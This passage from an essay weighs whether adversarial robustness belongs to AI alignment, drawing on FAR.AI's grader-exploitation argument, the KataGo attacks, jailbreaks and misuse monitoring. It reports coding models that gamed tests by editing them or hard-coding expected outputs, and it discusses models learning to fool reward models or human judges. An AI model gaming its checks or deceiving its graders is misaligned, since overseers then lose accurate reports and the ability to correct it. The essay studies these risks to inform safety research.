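Another reason is that many researchers outside alignment already work on robustness. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues found a sizeable literature on distribution shift and much less on wrong objectives, so they mostly reviewed existing work on distribution shift and explored ideas about wrong objectives. Hendrycks and a co-author later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that adversarial robustness was well known in machine learning while other safety problems remained extremely neglected. This matters to anyone choosing where to work, because ten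 newcomers add 1% to a field of 1,000 people but 20% to a field of 50.

All that work has also produced little, which makes the field even less attractive to newcomers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, rated adversarial robustness low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability. FAR.AI took the vulnerability seriously but was more excited about finding alignment methods that would work even if models stayed vulnerable. Carlini, who works in the field, was similarly frustrated by the lack of progress when he said that 9,000 papers "got nowhere".

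Some of the doubt is about what those papers studied. Justin Gilmer and others had already objected that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Carlini, made a similar point about malware, which doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector. They concluded that researchers should study a wider range of attacks. Some alignment researchers are harsher and conclude that work on tiny changes to pixels had little to do with making advanced AI safe.

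Finally, some people expect the problem to go away as AI improves. According to FAR.AI, the safety community has often assumed that adversarial robustness would be solved naturally. Shah, Irpan and colleagues put better capabilities first among their four remedies for AI mistakes. That expectation is more plausible for snow and odd road layouts than for attacks, where scale alone has helped much less. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about slow progress, since models became far more capable while defences barely improved.

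These reasons don't all support the same decision. Alignment researchers can safely ignore robustness if companies will pay for it or if more capable systems will become robust anyway. But if the reason is only that many people already work on the problem and it is difficult, it might remain unsolved, and alignment researchers would have to plan for that.

### Where laboratories put robustness now

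Shah, Irpan and colleagues' classification shows how robustness is divided up at a leading laboratory. They identify four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems. In misuse, a user deliberately has the AI cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the AI doesn't know its actions will cause harm. Their example is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

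The paper sets aside mistakes, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian, but other kinds of robustness are central to it. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training, is a defence against misuse. "Robust training", which aims to make a model do what its developers want even in unusual situations, is a defence against misalignment.

A sticker on a stop sign doesn't fit any of the four descriptions well. An adversary placed it, so it isn't an ordinary mistake, but the adversary isn't the car's user and the car doesn't know it is doing harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, but the attack most studied in driving still has no obvious place in one of the most detailed plans a laboratory has published.

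The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) also classify robustness as a protection against people who misuse AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI that does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. They recommend robustness, along with control methods and good governance, to reduce that risk.

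Outside reviewers, at least, now count OpenAI's work on robustness as safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Zaremba and colleagues' experiments on reasoning and attacks among the company's safety publications, alongside papers on training models not to scheme against their developers.

Anthropic's Alignment Science team works on preventing catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control, according to the company's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. That aim excludes ordinary car crashes but includes some robustness failures, because an attacker might manipulate a powerful model into causing a catastrophe. According to Anthropic's research pages, its engineering team builds the systems that make its Claude models "reliable and trustworthy", while the alignment team studies the risks of AI models and ways to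 keep future ones safe.

AI labs have therefore included robustness in their safety work mainly where an attacker could put a language model to harmful use. The engineers who build self-driving cars are still the ones responsible for keeping them from misreading ordinary streets.

Organisations that deal with physical products often divide the subject differently. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, puts robustness, security and safety under one heading in its AI principles. Its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* calls the three "interlinked" and gives cars as an example, because poor digital security can make a connected car unsafe. DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safety as successive layers of protection for its robots, each of which can stop a hazard that gets through the others. The same layers protect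 people from a robot that misreads a scene and from one that understands it but chooses a dangerous action.

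## Does the separation from alignment hold up?

Fabian Schimpf thinks the separation doesn't hold up. After about half a year of thinking about robustness, he wrote that most popular papers on it address short-term problems such as self-driving cars, although robustness is also critical to the long-term success of alignment. He objected to ending the discussion by saying that the problem looks unsolvable and that more capable models won't be fooled anyway.

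Several of his reasons concern outsiders who attack or misuse models. An attacker who jailbreaks a model with access to a computer may be able to run commands on it, which security engineers treat as a critical threat. Few collections of text are as large as the internet, so developers train their models on much the same text, and one attack may work on many models. And if models become more capable but stay easy to manipulate, more people will be able to do great damage with them.

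He also doubts that anyone can tell whether a model is robust. People have jailbroken language models with phrasings that no automatic search had found, so a model can pass every automatic test and still be vulnerable. He thinks the available defenses only treat the symptoms, except for proofs that cover small, precisely limited changes.

Of the reasons robustness matters, the closest to alignment is that a system could share our values and still do great harm if someone could make it misbehave and enough depended on it. Under Christiano's definition, such a system can count as aligned but incompetent, so robustness matters without being part of alignment. To show that the separation fails, a critic has to show that poor robustness can give a system the wrong goal.

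### When one model grades another

FAR.AI made that argument in 2023, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. It starts from the fact that people can't grade millions of answers by hand, so developers train a second model to help. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The main model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. The argument runs as follows:

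1. Most alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main one.
2. The helper is a neural network too, so some inputs will probably fool it.
3. Training searches for outputs that the helper scores highly, and an output that fools the helper may score better than a good one.
4. The search therefore tends to find the helper's mistakes, and the main model learns to exploit them.

Nobody has to intend this. The adversary can be the training algorithm, which needs no understanding of what it is exploiting.

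The search makes rare mistakes matter. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a higher score than any good answer. On randomly chosen answers, the grader almost never makes this mistake. If training instead works like generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the chance of ending up with a worthless one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

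This is about 1% for 100 answers and 63% for 10,000. An attacker with a sticker exploits the same gap between average-case and worst-case error.

FAR.AI subjectively rated how exposed different alignment methods are, based on whether the main model could fool its helper and whether it would have an incentive to.

| Method | How it works | Ability to fool the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
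| Learned reward model | A model scores the main model's outputs | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI systems help people judge work, for example by debating it | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | The main model copies human behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative distillation and amplification | Copies of an imitating model work together, and a new model learns from them | High | Low | Medium |
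| Auditing tools | Software tests or inspects the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The riskiest methods are those that directly reward the main model for fooling the helper. Imitation is safer because the main model only has to match what people did, but this also limits it to roughly human performance. An auditing tool gives no reward, so the main model is less likely to learn to fool it. But if developers change the training and try again after each failed audit, they may select a model that passes without being safe.

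In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly), a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so a car that circles the block whenever it sees certain stickers would be acceptable. The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

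### Can people correct the grader?

A critic argued in the online discussion of the essay that RLHF can work with a fallible reward model. When the main model starts to exploit a mistake in the reward model, people reviewing its answers see the bad ones and mark them down. The developers then update the reward model, and that exploit stops working. The reward model needs to be right only about the answers the main model currently gives. On this view, poor robustness makes training more expensive, because people have to grade more answers, but it doesn't leave the main model with the wrong goal.

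Developers can also limit how hard the main model optimises. They commonly train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(x)\right] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the main model, $\hat r(x)$ is the reward model's score for answer $x$, and $D$ measures how far the main model's answers have moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. In the earlier example, this is like choosing from 100 answers instead of 10,000.

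One of the essay's authors accepted much of this and thought that an improved version of RLHF might well be enough. The disagreement was partly over how much human work it would take to keep correcting the reward model. Updating it takes little work if one correction teaches it to reject a whole family of exploits. But if people have to correct exploits almost one by one, the developers might as well drop the reward model and have people grade the main model directly.

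Limiting optimisation may also keep the model from getting far beyond human ability, because it stays close to an original model that learned mostly from human work. Training it to go further would take longer and give it more chances to exploit the grader, and collecting new human judgements at that scale would be too expensive. The author also worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could create a tendency that later training only teaches the model to hide. The critic expected a fooled grader to have much milder consequences. The product would be worse, and the company would notice and fix it.

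One proposal from the exchange might prevent the early damage. After people correct the grader, developers would restore the main model to its state before the exploit and repeat that stretch of training. The final model would then never be rewarded for the mistakes people caught, although training would take longer.

Experience since then partly supports both sides. In 2025 and 2026, developers found coding models that passed automatic tests without doing the task, for example by changing the test or writing a program that only returned the expected answers. This is what FAR.AI's argument predicts, since training rewards whatever passes. It also fits the critic's reply, because people noticed the cheating and could correct the tests, though they can only correct the cases they notice. Many of these tests were ordinary programs, and making neural networks more robust wouldn't fix a badly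 written test.

Neural networks can also be poor graders. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites studies in which language models judging other models' answers were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Newer judges have probably improved, but the models they judge have improved too.

The reply therefore works well for tasks where people can recognise a bad answer. It works less well for tasks that people can't judge, which are the reason for developing scalable oversight. The critic accepted that people must not be fooled by the AI, but considered this a different problem from a neural network's robustness.

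### A superhuman player beaten by a weak one

Go provides the best evidence on whether great ability protects a system from an opponent that trains against it. Players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

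KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program instead played fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, which taught it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's parameters.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, but it worked mainly when KataGo played without searching ahead. The team stopped it with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass. When they repeated the training, the attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. This second attack was much harder to fix.

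The ring attack took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, but the attacker lost to human amateurs. Human experts also learned the attack and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

Go should have been an easy place to achieve robustness, because a player can make only a limited number of moves, every game has an opponent, and resisting attacks doesn't require playing worse against ordinary players. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to start a small share of training games from positions with rings, as KataGo's developer had already done. The second was to alternate for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist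 it. The third was to build a new program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's.

The team then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table lists the results by the number of positions the defended program examined before each move.

| Defence | Positions examined | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
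| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | – |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands the trick can handle them all about equally well, but the programs treated each variation as something new. The attack in the first row instead led KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, apparently because it relied on a recapture that the rules against repeating a position did not allow.

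In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the older design with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues report that the resulting network was more robust than an ordinary network of similar size but still had trouble with ring positions.

These experiments support the pessimistic side of the argument about updating graders. Each round taught KataGo to beat the latest attacker, usually in more than 95% of games, but the training didn't generalise to the next variation. Over the nine rounds, the attacks also took 18 times as much compute as the defences, so a developer who relied on this method would spend most of their compute looking for exploits.

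Some evidence also supports the optimistic side. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move, so the training had made KataGo considerably harder to beat. Nine rounds is also not many. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They suggest generating attacks with less compute, or letting the defender keep learning while someone attacks it.

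Go is only one game, and newer versions of KataGo may do better. KataGo's failure was also one of competence, since its goal throughout was to win. The danger for alignment is in what the attacker learned, because KataGo, used as a grader, would have given it top marks for playing badly.

### Stopping people from misusing a model

*Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) makes a case for robustness that doesn't involve graders. AI could help someone carry out a cyberattack or obtain a biological weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but attackers find prompts that get past the refusals, so the safeguard works only to the extent that it resists attack. The piece still suggests that robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety.

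Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* replies that a company can prevent much of this harm even if its model isn't very robust. That is plausible when people can use the model only through the company's own service, because the company can then watch for suspicious requests and close accounts.

Suppose that each attempt to get dangerous help succeeds with probability $s$, and that the company detects each attempt with probability $d$, blocks it and closes the account. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

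$$\frac{(1-d)\,s}{d + (1-d)\,s}$$

Monitoring and robustness work best together. Suppose 1% of attempts to fool a model would succeed, and the company detects 10% of attempts and closes the accounts responsible. An attacker then has an 8.3% chance of succeeding with each account, whereas without detection they could keep trying until something worked. But someone who can open 50 accounts has a 99% chance of succeeding with at least one, so the company also needs to know who its customers are. If it makes the model ten times harder to fool, the chance per account falls to 0.9%, and the chance with 50 accounts falls to about 36%.

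Redwood Research concedes that its approach doesn't help with models that anyone can download. No company monitors their use. Making these models more robust wouldn't be enough either, because users can retrain them to remove the refusals. Built-in safeguards on recent models can still be weak. In 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, on requests related to weapons of mass destruction and other serious threats, and described its safeguards as brittle.

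This argument gives safety researchers a reason to work on robustness, but it leaves Christiano's distinction intact. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping, the model has made a mistake about what it should do, but it might have had good intentions throughout.

### Is computer vision a small version of alignment?

Stanislav Fort, who has developed defences for vision models, thinks attacks on them are a small version of the alignment problem. People can recognise a tortoise but can't fully explain how they do it, so developers show a network many labelled pictures and hope it learns the same skill. Fort compares this to teaching an AI system human values, which people also can't write down completely. In both cases, the system can match people's judgements in nearly every ordinary test but differ badly from them in cases an attacker can find.

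Such cases can be both extremely rare and extremely numerous. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about $3^{3072}$, or $10^{1465}$, versions of the picture. Even if the network misclassified only one in a billion, there would be around $10^{1456}$ misclassified versions. A tester who tried versions at random would need about a billion attempts to find one, but an attack that follows the gradient might need only a few steps.

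Fort concludes that researchers will have to solve the vision problem on the way to alignment, and should start with it because it is simpler and has good benchmarks. The comparison is useful, but his conclusion goes too far. People nearly always agree on whether a picture shows a tortoise, whereas what counts as harmful depends on context, culture and personal values, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out. A vision defence might also depend on properties specific to images. Fort's own method is inspired by biological vision and combines an image at several scales, which has no obvious equivalent for text. If FAR.AI is right that developers can design alignment methods to tolerate fallible models, they may not have to solve the vision problem first.

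Fort and Schimpf disagree about whether people have similar weaknesses. Schimpf cites evidence that people react to some of the images that fool neural networks, and worries that someone could use this to create unusually powerful stimuli. Fort accepts that people can be misled when they see an image for a few hundredths of a second, but doubts that any small change to a picture of a cat could make someone with time to look think it was a rocket. The disagreement matters for RLHF because people are the final check on the grader. If a model could find answers that reliably misled people, collecting more human judgements would reinforce the error.

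### Does training on attacks only hide the problem?

Alex Ray objects to adversarial training as a path to aligned AI. He recalls rooms of research posters about small changes to images, nearly all presented, wrongly in his view, as work that would help with safety or alignment. He thinks adversarial training mainly makes models more capable. Researchers train the model to stop making the errors they can see, which leaves the errors they can't see. He also suspects that training against one kind of attack creates weaknesses to others.

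The Go results partly support him, because the defended programs beat the attacks their developers knew about and lost to new ones. His claim about capabilities fits image networks less well, because adversarial training made the robust networks in Bunzel's comparison less accurate on ordinary pictures. Ray's description fits a product such as a browsing agent better, because an agent that resists common attacks is easier to sell, even if rarer attacks still work.

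Ray accepts that training against a wide enough range of attacks could eventually produce a very robust model, if evidence shows that adversarial training removes more weaknesses than it adds. Even then, the model would still need the right goals. A coding model that had learned to cheat would still cheat after it became harder for outsiders to manipulate.

### What carries over from driving

Few of the technical defences for cars apply directly to language models. Randomized smoothing depends on a limit to the size of a change, and the voting defence on a limit to the size of a sticker. Neither limit has a natural counterpart for language models, because users can write anything. Adversarial training can be used for any kind of model, but the Go experiments suggest that it would have the same main weakness there.

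The engineering around the network carries over better. In Wong and colleagues' driving simulation, a simple GPS-based rule kept a car in its lane after a pattern had fooled its network. The rule about passing likewise protected KataGo until the attacker found another way to win. FAR.AI similarly prefers alignment methods that tolerate faults. For example, developers could check a model with several independent tools and keep some of them out of its training.

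But independence is harder to preserve in training than on the road. Snow may blind a camera and a lidar together, but the weather doesn't adapt to make that more likely. Training that rewards a model for satisfying two graders will favour answers that both wrongly accept, however rare those answers are.

The lessons about testing are the most useful, and language model researchers risk having to relearn them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that researchers broke more than 50 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them. In vision, they had a powerful general tool for this, gradient descent, which a speaker in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes as essentially the only way to generate adversarial examples. Gradients are much less effective on text, because an attacker has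 to replace whole words rather than adjust numbers slightly. Automatic attacks often fail even against language models with no defences, while people still find jailbreaks by hand. Withstanding automatic attacks may therefore be very weak evidence that a new defence works.

Outside checks are also harder to do. Even the smallest language models in common robustness tests have more than seven billion parameters, so few academic groups can afford to retest every defence. Companies keep their best models private and change them without notice. When an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has added a filter for that attack.

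The paper recommends simpler tests, such as whether an attacker can make a model reveal a secret key or use a slur. Anyone can check the result without using another model as a judge. Existing benchmarks often mix robustness with disagreements about what a model should do, for instance by counting copied text as a security failure even if the developer never trained the model to avoid copying. This is a good reason to separate robustness from alignment in experiments, even for someone who thinks the two fields depend on each other.

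Driving research shows that results from simpler tests may not hold for the complete system. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, fooling the detector often failed to make the car run a stop sign. The paper acknowledges the same difficulty with language models, which companies surround with filters and monitoring. A key that leaks from a model in a laboratory might not get past those safeguards, so the complete system needs testing as well.

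Driving also suggests that relying on companies to pay for robustness may be risky. Waymo has to fix a car that drives into a construction zone, because everyone can see the failure and regulators can take the car off the freeway. A fooled grader is easier to miss, since it raises the main model's scores. An AI company would still have a strong incentive to fix the grader if customers noticed that the answers were worse, but a much weaker one if the answers fooled customers too.
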